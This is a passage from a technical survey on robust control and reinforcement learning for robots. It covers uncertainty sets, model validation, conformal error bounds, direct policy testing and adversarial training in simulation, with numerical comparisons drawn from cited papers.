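Another approach, known as "lightning does not strike twice", lets the adversary depart from the nominal model at most k times in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far, j, to the state. At each step the adversary either keeps the nominal probabilities or uses the worst probabilities in the set, which raises j by one. The planner can still solve the problem with a Bellman equation, using k + 1 copies of each state.

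In the ten-stage example, the floor is 0.329 with a limit of one departure from the nominal model, 0.311 with a limit of two and 0.197 with a limit of ten. But if the friction is constant and differs from its nominal value, the plant departs from the model at all ten stages, so a set with a limit below ten does not contain it. Limiting the number of departures is better suited to rare, separate faults, such as patches of ice. The controller also needs a count of the departures so far, and a robot usually cannot distinguish a departure from an unlucky outcome under the nominal model.

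A more general class, the k-rectangular sets, can handle the shared parameter if it has only a few possible values. The number k bounds how many different sets of models can remain for the rest of the run once the controller knows some of the earlier transition probabilities. Suppose δ can only be −0.05, 0 or 0.05. The probabilities at any one stage determine δ, so the remaining set is either the original set or one of three single models, and k is 4. A planner that tracks the remaining set obtains the correct floor, 0.343.

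If δ can take any value in the range, there are infinitely many possible remaining sets and no finite k is enough. The theory also assumes the controller sees the actual transition probabilities of past stages. A real robot sees only successes and failures, so when it has choices to make, a floor computed for the better-informed controller may be too high.

### A numerical comparison

Goyal and Grand-Clement compared factor sets with s-rectangular sets in two simulated problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine with eight levels of wear. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient, whose condition is one of five health states or death. A higher dose gives a lower reward because it is more invasive. Goyal and Grand-Clement estimated the factors from the nominal model, then let the adversary change each probability or factor entry by at most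 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09, and also limited the total change. They also tested the robust policies on 10,000 random models near the nominal one.

The table gives their results for the drug problem with the largest limit, 0.09. They scaled returns so that the best nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal model.

| | Nominal policy | Factor-based policy | s-rectangular policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the nominal model | 100 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
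| Worst case over the factor set | 35.6 | 36.6 | – |
| Worst case over the s-rectangular set | 31.5 | – | 38.7 |
| Average over random models | – | 73.8 | 64.9 |

The factor-based policy's performance is 7.1 lower in the nominal model and 0.9 higher in its worst case. The s-rectangular policy's performance is 10.4 lower in the nominal model but 7.2 higher in its own worst case. The factor-based policy does better on random models, but these seldom resemble the worst case, so policies close to the nominal policy have an advantage in this test.

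In the machine problem, the factor-based policy was always the same as the nominal policy. With a limit of 0.09, it averaged 97.6 on the random models, compared with 95.8 for the s-rectangular policy. The s-rectangular policy also had to randomise. Goyal and Grand-Clement note that randomised policies can be hard to interpret and implement.

The two sets also differ in size, so these results do not show that the shared factors made the difference. In the machine problem, the s-rectangular adversary has one budget for both actions in a state and can use all of it on the action that the policy takes. Its limit for that action is √2, or 1.41, times the factor adversary's. The nominal policy's worst-case loss is 1.46 to 1.48 times as large over the s-rectangular set as over the factor set, so the difference in size could explain most of the gap. The equivalence theorem also supports this explanation,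 since the rewards in neither problem depend on the next state.

### How the cost grows with the radius

A designer can also reduce conservatism by choosing a smaller radius. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate how much the radius can worsen performance for linear plants with quadratic costs. They assume known dynamics, so only the distribution of the disturbances and measurement noise is uncertain. The designer minimises the worst expected cost over all zero-mean distributions within a radius ρ of N recorded samples, measured by a Wasserstein distance based on squared movements.

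If this set contains the true distribution, the robust controller's true cost exceeds that of the best linear controller by at most a fraction

2ρ(2β + ρ)/σ²,

where β is the largest standard deviation of the samples in any direction and σ is the smallest true standard deviation. The limit grows linearly when ρ is small and quadratically when it is large. With β = σ = 1, it is 4 per cent at ρ = 0.01, 42 per cent at 0.1 and 600 per cent at 1.

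The proof compares the robust controller with an ideal controller designed for the true distribution. The robust controller's true cost is at most its worst-case cost, because the set contains the true distribution. Its worst-case cost is at most the ideal controller's worst-case cost, because the robust controller minimises the worst case. The ideal controller's worst-case cost is not far above its true cost, because the cost depends only on the covariance of the disturbances and noise, which varies only by a limited amount within the set.

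This is an upper limit, and a small amount of robustness can improve performance. Martin and Belgioioso simulated an unstable two-state system over five steps. With 50 or 100 samples, the true cost fell at first as the radius increased from near zero, because the controller became less sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution. With many more samples, the cost rose steadily with the radius.

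The radius that performs well may be much smaller than the radius needed to guarantee that the set contains the true distribution. With β = σ = 1, keeping the extra cost below 10 per cent requires a radius of about 0.025. But for small radii, the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows as 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of random quantities in a run. With the simulation's 14 random quantities, halving the radius would require about 16,000 times as many samples. A designer with less data can still choose a small radius by testing how the controller performs, but without that guarantee.

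### When only the guarantee gets worse

In *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) give an example in which the radius θ has a simple physical meaning. A position x changes at the rate u + w, where the controller picks u between −1 and 1 and w is a disturbance with nominal mean zero. The cost increases with distance from x = 0. At each instant, the adversary can choose any distribution of w within Wasserstein distance θ of the nominal one.

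Only the mean of w affects the motion, and the adversary can shift it by up to θ. The guaranteed cost is therefore the same as for a controller that faces no adversary but can only use actions up to 1 − θ. If speeds are in metres per second and θ = 0.5, returning from one metre away takes two seconds in the worst case instead of one. At θ = 1, the controller cannot guarantee getting any closer to zero.

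For any θ below 1, however, the robust policy is the same as the nominal one, which is to push towards zero as hard as possible. The designer loses no performance on the nominal plant. The guaranteed cost is higher, but it is a more reliable prediction. Gim and colleagues tested a simple control rule in about 1,000 trials, with disturbance distributions estimated from only ten samples. The true cost exceeded the nominal prediction in 51 per cent of trials and the robust prediction in 8 per cent, when the radius was estimated from the same ten samples.

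In other problems, the policy does change. Gim and colleagues also computed production plans for two products with uncertain demand. With zero stock of the first product and 0.5 of the second, production of the first rose from 51 to 79 per cent of capacity as θ increased from 0 to 0.4. But the largest backlog at which the controller produced at full capacity fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. The cost of a backlog levels off as the backlog grows, so the benefit of reducing a large one may not justify the cost of production. The guaranteed cost when starting with zero stock of both products rose by 52 per cent.

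### What rectangular sets protect against

Defenders of rectangular sets reply that some of the additional models are possible. Suppose the five stages that succeed with probability 0.9 + δ come first, and the joints warm up so that δ rises from −0.05 to 0.05 after the fifth stage. Every stage then succeeds with probability 0.85, and the robot completes the task with probability 0.197. The higher floor of 0.343 is valid only if the friction stays constant.

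Grand-Clément gives a more extreme example with two states, A and B, in which the system earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to A and another always sends it to B. The uncertainty set, which is not rectangular, contains these two models and all their mixtures. If γ = 0.9 and the system starts in A, a plant that follows any fixed model in the set earns at least 5.0 out of a possible 10. But a plant that alternates between the two extreme models changes state at every step and earns nothing. The smallest rectangular set containing these models gives the correct lower bound of zero because it includes a single model that always changes state.

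A rectangular floor can also cover a plant with hidden state, such as a motor temperature that the model leaves out. To an observer who cannot measure the temperature, the next-state probabilities depend on the history as well as on the current state and action. As an earlier section showed, if the set is closed and rectangular, an adversary facing a memoryless policy gains nothing by changing the model, even if it uses the whole history to do so. The floor therefore holds for the hidden-state plant if the distribution of the next state lies in the set after every possible history. The designer does not have to model the temperature, provided that the reward depends only on states and actions in the model.

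This condition can require a very large set. In the model predictive control example, a one-step motor delay could put the cart's next position 0.6 units from the prediction, on a track 2 units long. A set large enough to cover such errors may give a performance floor too low to be useful.

This argument also does not cover policies with memory. The learning policy for the toy robot earned 4.29 when the better stride stayed the same but only 0.45 when an adversary could change it before every stride. Controllers that see only part of the state need memory, and for them a fixed model and one that can change at every step may have different worst cases, even with a rectangular set (Suilen, 2026, *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). Letting the model change gives a valid floor on performance, but that floor may be too low for a plant that stays the same.

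### Softer objectives

Designers can also accept a weaker guarantee than the best worst-case return. Goyal and Grand-Clement cite work by Delage and Mannor on percentile criteria, which maximise the return that a policy achieves with a chosen probability. Like DORAEMON's success requirement, these criteria limit the frequency of bad returns but not their size. With a required probability of 90 per cent, a designer would choose policy A from the domain randomisation example, which earns 10 in 95 per cent of draws, even if its return in the other draws were −2,000 instead of −20.

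A Bayesian designer starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with data. This can allow a much smaller uncertainty set, because a lower bound on one policy's return does not require the set to contain the plant. Suppose ten parameters have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. A ball that contains all ten true values with 95 per cent probability must extend 4.3 standard deviations in every direction. If the return is roughly linear in the parameters, a 95 per cent lower bound for one policy needs to allow for only 1.6 standard deviations in the direction that lowers its return most. The possible loss is then about 2.6 times smaller. But the 95 per cent figure depends on the designer's initial distribution being correct, and the smaller set cannot guarantee the plant's stability with the same confidence.

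The Bayesian approach also assumes that the unknown parameters stay fixed throughout the run. Grand-Clément instead considers an adversary who chooses a distribution over models for each state. Nature then draws new transition probabilities from that distribution at every step. Only the average transition probabilities matter in this setting, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust Markov decision process over those averages.

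Regret criteria compare a policy's return in each model with the best possible return in that model, and minimise the largest shortfall. For the toy robot with a constant p between 0.2 and 0.7, choosing each stride by coin toss gives the highest worst-case return, 2.37, but can fall 1.42 short of the best policy. Taking the long stride 40 per cent of the time reduces the largest shortfall to 1.14 but lowers the worst-case return to 2.18. This policy takes the short stride more often because the short stride's advantage at p = 0.2 is larger than the long stride's at p = 0.7.

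Regret is useful when one model is bad for every policy, because that model then has little influence on the choice. For the same reason, a small regret does not mean that the return will be acceptable. Regret can also be hard to compute, since the best policy changes with the model. Even Petrik and colleagues' problem, which compares a policy with a single baseline controller, is NP-hard.

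## Can the uncertainty set be shown to contain the real plant?

Most of the guarantees so far have the form "if the plant P is in the uncertainty set U, then J(π, P) is at least J₀". The theorem doesn't prove that P is in U, and no calculation on U alone could, because such a calculation doesn't involve the plant. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, make this point about robust control, where the theory covers only the model and not the physical system. The simulation lemma has the same form, but it assumes a limit on the one-step error instead of assuming that P is in U.

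Evidence for containment comes from engineering tolerances, from statistical estimates, and from checks that the set is consistent with recorded data.

Tolerances are usually the easiest evidence to obtain. A supplier may state that a motor's strength is within 10 per cent of its rated value, and somebody has probably measured it. But a plant can change after it leaves the factory. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes a military specification for flight control that lists environmental changes, ageing, wear, minor failures, irregular power supplies and mistakes in maintenance, in addition to errors in the model. The tolerances also have to hold at the same time. If each of ten independent parameters is within its range 95 per cent of the time, all ten are within range only about 60 per cent of the time.

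A tolerance also covers only errors in parameters the model has, and a model with rigid legs, for example, has no parameter for flexing. Lehtomaki and colleagues add that a model is usually accurate only for inputs up to some size and rate of change, and that engineers rarely record this range.

### Estimating the transition probabilities

With enough data, a designer can centre the set on the observed frequencies and calculate its radius. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) describes the standard calculation, which dates back to Weissman et al. (2003).

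The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If there are S possible next states, there are 2^S events, one for each set of next states. For a single event, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its frequency in n independent samples exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more. The limit is e^(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one event is therefore at most 2^S e^(−nε²/2). Setting this equal to the permitted chance of error δ gives

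n = (2/ε²) ln(2^S/δ).

For 100 possible next states, an L1 error of at most 0.02 and 95 per cent confidence, n is about 360,000, or two hours of data at 50 decisions a second, for one action in one state. To cover 100 states and four actions with a single 95 per cent guarantee, the robot needs 157 million transitions, or 36 days of continuous operation, even if it visits every state-action pair equally often. With γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma would still put almost half the maximum return at risk.

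A tighter error bound would not reduce this number much in the hardest case. If all 100 next states are equally likely, even the average L1 error stays above 0.02 until n reaches about 160,000. If only five next states are possible and the designer knows which five, 32,000 samples are enough. Petrik and Russell test a version that treats every transition missing from the data as impossible. This is risky for a walking robot, because a fall with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 73 per cent chance of being absent from 32,000 samples.

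They also build smaller sets with the Bayesian approach from the previous section. In a test with five next states and a target of 95 per cent, the standard sets never produced a floor above the true return, so they were larger than necessary. A Bayesian set tailored to the values of the next states failed 5 per cent of the time, as intended. However, they drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the method assumed, so the test does not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

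Continuous sensor readings have infinitely many possible values. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer explain that, without assumptions about the distribution, no one can state in advance how many samples will bring the total variation error below a given level. One can still compute a bound from the data afterwards, but it is uninformative if no reading occurs twice. Wasserstein sets avoid this problem but require another assumption. The set that Martin and Belgioioso use contains the true distribution of disturbances with high probability only if that distribution has light tails, meaning that very large disturbances are extremely rare, which a short record cannot confirm.

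### What the sample count assumes

The figure of 360,000 assumes that the samples are independent. Suppose a robot slips on 20 per cent of steps on dry days and 40 per cent on damp days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The long-run probability of slipping is 30 per cent. If the designer collects all the data in one day, the estimate will be close to either 20 or 40 per cent, an L1 error of about 0.2, which is ten times the calculated radius. More samples from the same day would not reduce this error, because it depends on how many days the data cover.

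The calculation also requires a state that includes everything that affects the transition probabilities. Suppose a joint stops short with probability 0.1 when its motor is cool and 0.3 when it is hot, and the model leaves out temperature. If the motor was hot for 10 per cent of the recorded steps, the estimate is 0.12. Under a new policy that works the motor harder and keeps it hot for 80 per cent of the steps, the probability is 0.26. The estimate was accurate for the old policy, but its L1 error under the new one is 0.28.

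Finally, the plant must not change. Wear that moves 0.01 of the probability from one outcome to another uses up the whole radius of 0.02 by itself. A robot that walked for 36 days to collect the data would probably wear enough to move more than that. The designer could discard the older data, but the radius would then have to grow.

Set-membership identification, described in the section on model predictive control, replaces the assumption of independent samples with an assumed limit on the noise.

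### Testing whether the set could have produced the data

Smith and Doyle ask whether any model in the set, combined with any permitted noise, could have produced the recorded inputs and outputs. Data can sometimes settle this question, and they invalidate the set if the answer is no. For a large class of the models used in H-infinity control, Smith and Doyle turn a necessary condition for a fit into a quadratic optimisation problem. The test assumes nothing about the plant, not even that it is linear, but their version requires noise of limited energy and measurements in the frequency domain. They call these requirements very restrictive for designing experiments.

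Suppose a designer assumes that a motor turns a command u into a torque of (1 + Δ)u + w, where Δ is at most 0.1 in size and the noise w at most 0.05. A reading of 1.12 for a command of 1 fits these limits, for example with Δ = 0.1 and w = 0.02. For a command of 2, the largest torque they allow is 2.25, so a reading of 2.30 invalidates the set. It doesn't show which limit is wrong, because raising either the limit on Δ to 0.125 or the limit on w to 0.1 would explain the reading. Smith and Doyle note that an engineer can often attribute the discrepancy entirely to noise or entirely to model error, and in practice runs many experiments to separate the two.

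If some model in the set fits the data, the set has passed one test. Smith and Dullerud (2002), in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, conclude that an experiment can invalidate a model but never validate it. Data that fit "corroborate" the model, but the next experiment may still invalidate it. The test gives a lower bound on the mismatch, whereas a performance guarantee needs an upper bound.

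A motor that responds one step late shows the difference. The nominal model has no delay, so the unmodelled part Δ must turn each command into the difference between the previous command and the present one. Smith and Dullerud give a simple test for records without noise. A causal linear Δ of norm at most b, which may vary over time, can explain the record if and only if, up to every step, the size of its output so far is at most b times the size of its input so far. (Size is again the square root of the total energy.)

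| Ten-step experiment | Smallest b that explains the record |
|---|---|
| Constant command | 1.00 |
| One pulse, then no command | 1.41 |
| Command that alternates between +1 and −1 | 1.92 |
| True norm of the error | 2.00 |

An experiment can reveal an error only if it excites that error. If the designer had assumed b = 1.5, the results from the constant command and the pulse would have been consistent with the set, and only the alternating command would have contradicted it. Longer alternating commands bring the result closer to 2, but no finite record reaches it.

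The test becomes harder when a model has several uncertain parts. Smith and Dullerud report that the exact problem is NP-hard for some structures. They offer a convex test that can prove a set invalid but may miss some invalid sets. *Model Validation for Uncertain Systems* (Smith, 1990) applies the method to a laboratory process-control experiment to show the limitations of uncertain models in describing a physical system.

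### Sets that come from an experiment

Designers can also construct the uncertainty set from experimental data. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2000), in *Model Validation for Robust Control and Controller Validation*, contrast this with mainstream robust control, which assumes its sets in advance. They fit a linear model to recorded inputs and outputs and compute an ellipsoid that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. They also give an exact test of whether a controller stabilises every model in the set, so the designer need not enlarge the ellipsoid to fit a standard form.

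The set depends heavily on the experiment: changing the input signal, or the controller running while the plant is recorded, gives a different set, though each contains the plant with the same probability. A recording of slow movements contains little information about a fast vibration, so the set will be wide at that frequency. Gevers and colleagues therefore measure the size of a set by how much its models' behaviour under feedback could differ from the nominal model's. If one set is smaller than another by this measure at every frequency, at least as many controllers pass their sufficient stability test for the smaller set. The designer can use this measure to choose an informative experiment. The 95 per cent probability still applies if the experiment is chosen in advance, but not if the designer runs ten experiments and keeps the most convenient result.

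This probability also depends on the plant being linear and unchanging, and on the noise statistics staying constant. The method can allow for a model that is too simple, but one way of doing so assumes that the missing dynamics are random.

A related approach is to look for the smallest uncertainty that makes the model's possible outputs enclose every measurement. It makes no claim about probability. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* does this with measurements from a series of test cases on a physical robot. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, extend the idea to contact, which the smooth error bounds of earlier sections exclude, and apply it to two robots with three degrees of freedom each. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that safety results carry over from the model to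 the plant if and only if the model's possible outputs include every output the plant can produce. An engineer can check this condition on a finite set of samples but cannot prove from them that it holds in general. A set fitted to enclose the data automatically passes an invalidation test on the same data, so a real test requires new data.

### Conformal bounds on model error

Conformal prediction estimates how likely new data are to fall outside such a set. The designer records calibration runs on the plant and gives each a score, such as the largest model error during the run. If these scores and the score of a new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the symmetry argument used for the validators in the stopping method also applies here. With 19 calibration runs, the chance that the new run has a higher score than all 19 is at most 5 per cent.

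Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use this bound to design controllers. The controller must shrink a measure of distance from the target state at a set rate, even if the model error is as large as the bound and points in the worst direction. With the chosen probability, the real state then converges at that rate for the length of the run. The plant need not be linear, and the number of calibration runs needed does not depend on the number of states. A confidence of 1 − δ requires at least (1−δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 95 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

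The conformal bound needs so little data partly because its guarantee is weaker. The 360,000 samples give 95 per cent confidence that the set contains the transition probabilities. If it does, the floor is valid for every future run. Under the conformal bound, each new run has a 95 per cent chance of staying within the limit, so about one in twenty may exceed it. That 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent runs, about one calibration in seven gives a limit that covers fewer than 90 per cent of future runs. The designer needs 59 calibration runs to be 95 per cent sure that the limit covers at least 95 per cent of future runs.

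The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which is easy to violate in control. The designer calibrates with one controller and uses the bound to design another, which takes the plant to different states. If the model error grows with the square of a robot's walking speed and the new controller doubles that speed, the errors will be four times as large as those in calibration. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow the control inputs to differ between runs, but they still assume that the scores are exchangeable. If the scores are not, a weighted version of the guarantee gives a lower confidence level. If swapping the new score with any calibration score changes the joint distribution of the scores by a total variation distance of 0.1, the guarantee can drop from 95 to about 85 per cent. The designer would have to know that distance, which depends on the unknown plant. Hsu and Tsukamoto tested their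 method on four simulated control problems.

Several papers from 2026 adapt the method to particular settings. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* calibrates the deviation between the nominal and real trajectories over a distribution of planning problems, then tightens the constraints by that amount. The calibration applies only to new problems from the same distribution. *Pixels to Proofs* plans in a learned, compressed representation of the state and calibrates one set for the prediction error and another for the region covered by the data. Keeping the plan inside that region makes the controller less likely to exploit untested states.

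*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) lets the error bound vary with the state and action. It assumes that the error changes smoothly, so that it can give a bound that holds with high probability away from the training data. This smoothness assumption is close to the Lipschitz assumption that earlier sections had to make about the plant. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) bounds the error at each step and adds up the failure probabilities. For 95 per cent confidence over 100 steps, each step can have a failure probability of only 0.05 per cent, which requires at least 1,999 calibration scores.

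Another option is to keep adjusting the bound while the plant runs, as in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026). The paper's safety guarantee concerns the long run. A failure rate of 5 per cent would permit 5,000 failures in 100,000 steps, and at 50 decisions a second these could all occur within 100 seconds.

### Testing the policy itself

A designer who has to run the new controller on the plant to recalibrate the bound could measure its return directly instead. If the return lies between 0 and 1 and the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is no lower than

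the observed average − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 600 trials, the subtracted term is 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation uses no model or uncertainty set. Delay, contact and hidden temperatures need no special treatment, because every trial runs on the real plant.

The result applies only to the policy tested. If the designer tries 20 policies and picks the best, each needs about 1,200 trials for the same guarantee, and a retrained policy needs new trials. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, so trials on dry floors give no bound for wet ones. An average can also hide rare accidents, and ruling them out takes many more trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot falls in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a fall. Most importantly, a direct test can reveal that a controller is dangerous only by running it, which may damage the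 plant, whereas a robust calculation can reject the controller before anyone switches it on.

Fewer trials may be enough if the returns vary little. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that places imaginary bets against each possible value of the average and rules out the values against which the bets would have won too much. The researchers took a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects, the 90 per cent interval for its average score was 0.187 wide, compared with 0.32 from Hoeffding's inequality.

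They then simulated the 60 real trials and 700 more, and corrected the average simulated score by the average difference between the paired real and simulated scores. This narrowed the interval to 0.16, which would have taken over a quarter more hardware trials without the simulations. The correction keeps the interval valid even if the simulator is badly wrong, but a poor simulator gives no benefit. In another experiment, where the real and simulated scores had almost no correlation, adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

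Badithela and colleagues note that most studies report only 20 to 40 hardware trials. With 30 trials, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.22 below the observed average. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with confidence bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks the results, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. With an ordinary confidence interval, stopping early would raise the chance of error above the stated level.

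Direct testing therefore also depends on the assumption that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the robot will face. The designer no longer has to describe the plant's dynamics, but still has to know where and how people will use the robot.

### Margins without proof of containment

Robust-control practitioners can reply that a margin is useful even if nobody has proved that the uncertainty set contains the real plant. The specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote requires stability margins because engineers expect errors they cannot list in full. On this view, a margin is a design measure, like the safety factor of a bridge. If two controllers perform equally well on the nominal model, the designer should prefer the one that tolerates larger errors, even without knowing the size of the real error.

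The argument is sound as long as the margin measures the right kind of error. A controller that tolerates every error of norm up to 0.4 will stabilise every plant that a limit of 0.2 would cover. But a controller can have a large margin against one kind of error and almost none against another, as in NASA's crosstalk and notch examples. In a similar two-loop example from Lehtomaki and colleagues, reading one standard plot as if there were a single loop suggests that the gain can increase without limit and the phase can shift by 106 degrees. The plot does not show how strongly the second command acts on the first state. If that strength is 100, a leak of slightly more than 4 per cent of the first command into the second state makes the system unstable.

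The military specification would not have caught this, because it had engineers vary one feedback path at a time. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that on an aircraft, a change in speed or altitude alters the effect of every control surface at once. Their own measure covers simultaneous changes, and the structured singular value later let engineers specify which combinations are possible. Each improvement made the margin a better measure, but the engineer still had to decide which errors to include.

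Margins are more convincing when combined with data. An invalidation test gives the smallest model error that could explain the measurements, which the designer can compare with the error that the controller tolerates. If the controller tolerates three times the largest error that any experiment has required, that is reasonable evidence in its favour, though not proof. In the delay example, the alternating command required an error of 1.92, so a controller certified only up to 1.5 would have lost its guarantee. Smith and Doyle suggest repeating the test during operation to detect faults, with a gradual rise in the required error indicating deterioration and a sudden jump indicating a failure. This can warn the operator that the margin is shrinking, but only if signs of trouble appear before a fall.

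A margin also cannot fully replace an estimate of the real error. Extra robustness often reduces performance, as the previous section showed, so the designer has to limit it. Deciding that a tolerance of 20 per cent is enough and that 40 per cent would be wasteful involves a judgement about how far the plant is likely to be from the model.

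## Does adversarial or worst-case training help on physical robots?

Designers of legged robots can rarely prove that an uncertainty set contains the real dynamics, and exact robust planning cannot handle the number of states these robots have. They can, however, train a neural network against an adversary in simulation and test whether it works better on the robot. Hardware evidence so far suggests that training on difficult simulated cases can reduce falls and violations of safety limits. There is much less evidence that it beats well-designed domain randomisation, and in one comparison on a walking robot, plain randomisation did better.

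### A second learner that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method. It borrows from H-infinity control the idea that a model error acts like an extra force on the robot. If a robot's torso is 1 kg heavier than in the simulator, the effect on its motion is roughly that of a 9.8-newton downward force, plus a force opposing its acceleration of 1 newton for each metre per second squared. An adversary that can apply such forces can imitate the error without changing the simulated mass.

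The method trains two networks, a protagonist and an adversary. The protagonist controls the joints and receives the task reward. The adversary observes the same state, pushes the robot at points the designer chose, and receives the negative of that reward. It pushes a simulated one-legged hopper on the foot and a two-legged walker on both feet. Training updates the protagonist a set number of times while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary while the protagonist stays fixed, and repeats.

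The designer also limits the force the adversary can apply. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very high limit lets the adversary stop the protagonist from ever completing the task. Pinto and colleagues report that learning becomes unstable when the forces are very large.

If the two learners reached an exact equilibrium, the protagonist's return would be a lower bound on its return under any disturbance within the force limit, as in a robust Markov decision process. Alternating updates may never reach one. In the toy robot example, the long stride lands well with probability p, which lies between 0.2 and 0.7. If each learner trains until it has the best response to the other, the robot learns the short stride against p = 0.2. The adversary then moves p to 0.7, the robot switches to the long stride, and the adversary returns p to 0.2, which restarts the cycle.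 The robot never learns the robust policy, which is to toss a coin before each stride. If training stops just after the robot's turn, the recorded return is 3.8 for the short stride or 3.3 for the long one, but their worst-case returns are only 1.4 and 0.9.

The protagonist's return against a trained adversary is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, because a better adversary might lower it further. A guarantee needs a lower bound. It also needs the containment assumption, which is that the real plant behaves like the simulator plus some push the adversary is allowed to apply.

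### Tests that transfer between simulators

Pinto and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. For each task, they trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without it. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the best policy earned a return of 5,444 with the adversary and 5,093 without it. On the walker, the returns were 5,854 and 5,418. Results on the other three tasks were nearly equal. When the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their return. But the baseline policies were trained in a single simulator whose settings never varied, so these results do not show that an adversary is better than randomising the simulator.

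Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) included that comparison, also in simulation, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. Their adversary added at most 0.25 to motor commands that range from −1 to 1. They trained each method ten times and tested it on eight combinations of friction values not used for tuning. The table gives the average returns.

| | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
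|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

With several adversaries, the algorithm picks one at random for each simulated run. Vinitsky and colleagues explain the benefit with the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. With several adversaries, it has to prepare for wind from either side. Their hopper results fit this explanation. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs, while policies trained against three coped with unfamiliar ones.

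Domain randomisation had the highest return on two of the three robots, but it had the advantage of training on the same ranges of mass and friction that Vinitsky and colleagues used to tune the other methods. On the half-cheetah, it did worse than training without any protection, because the policy had learned to run well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the default, domain randomisation became the most robust method on that robot. The ranking therefore depended on the friction range, which the designer had to choose.

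*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger simulated comparison. It tests 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under 273 settings that disturb the dynamics, sensors, motor commands, timing or task. The main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones in 220 settings, with five training runs per algorithm. On each task, scores of 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns.

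The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average than the others under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups scored much lower as the disturbances grew. When several disturbances acted together, the best robust algorithms scored less than half of what they had without disturbances. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the underlying learning algorithms, which also differ in strength.

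An algorithm's intended purpose was a poor guide to which disturbances it did best under. A version of domain randomisation, which targets errors in the dynamics, did best under those errors and under delays in execution. An algorithm trained against false sensor readings did best under sensor errors and altered motor commands. Among algorithms that learn from a fixed log, the best one depended on the kind of disturbance. An overall average therefore depends on the mixture of disturbances in the benchmark, and a robot with unreliable sensors may need a different algorithm from one with a poorly modelled motor.

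A policy can also earn high returns while violating its constraints. On a simulated drawer-opening task, domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent performance of SPiDR, a method discussed below. But SPiDR stayed within the budget for joint-limit violations in 84 per cent of runs, while domain randomisation never did.

In simulated benchmarks, researchers can make controlled comparisons by repeating a run thousands of times and changing one parameter at a time. They can also test conditions that would destroy a robot. They know exactly how the test simulator differs from the training simulator, but nobody knows exactly how a real robot differs from it. A benchmark therefore cannot establish where the simulator is wrong about a particular robot, or by how much. For example, if both simulators treat a flexible leg as rigid, the scores won't measure the effect of the leg bending.

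### Hardware demonstrations

A successful run on a real robot shows that a training method can be good enough, but not that a simpler one would have failed. For example, *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree B1 with standard domain randomisation, including sensor noise, delays and random pushes. The robot walked on concrete, grass and loose dirt, crawled under obstacles and opened doors without a camera. This is good evidence that randomisation can be enough for demanding tasks. Finding out whether the random pushes helped, or whether pushes chosen by an adversary would have helped more, would require comparing this policy with one trained without pushes and one trained with adversarial pushes.

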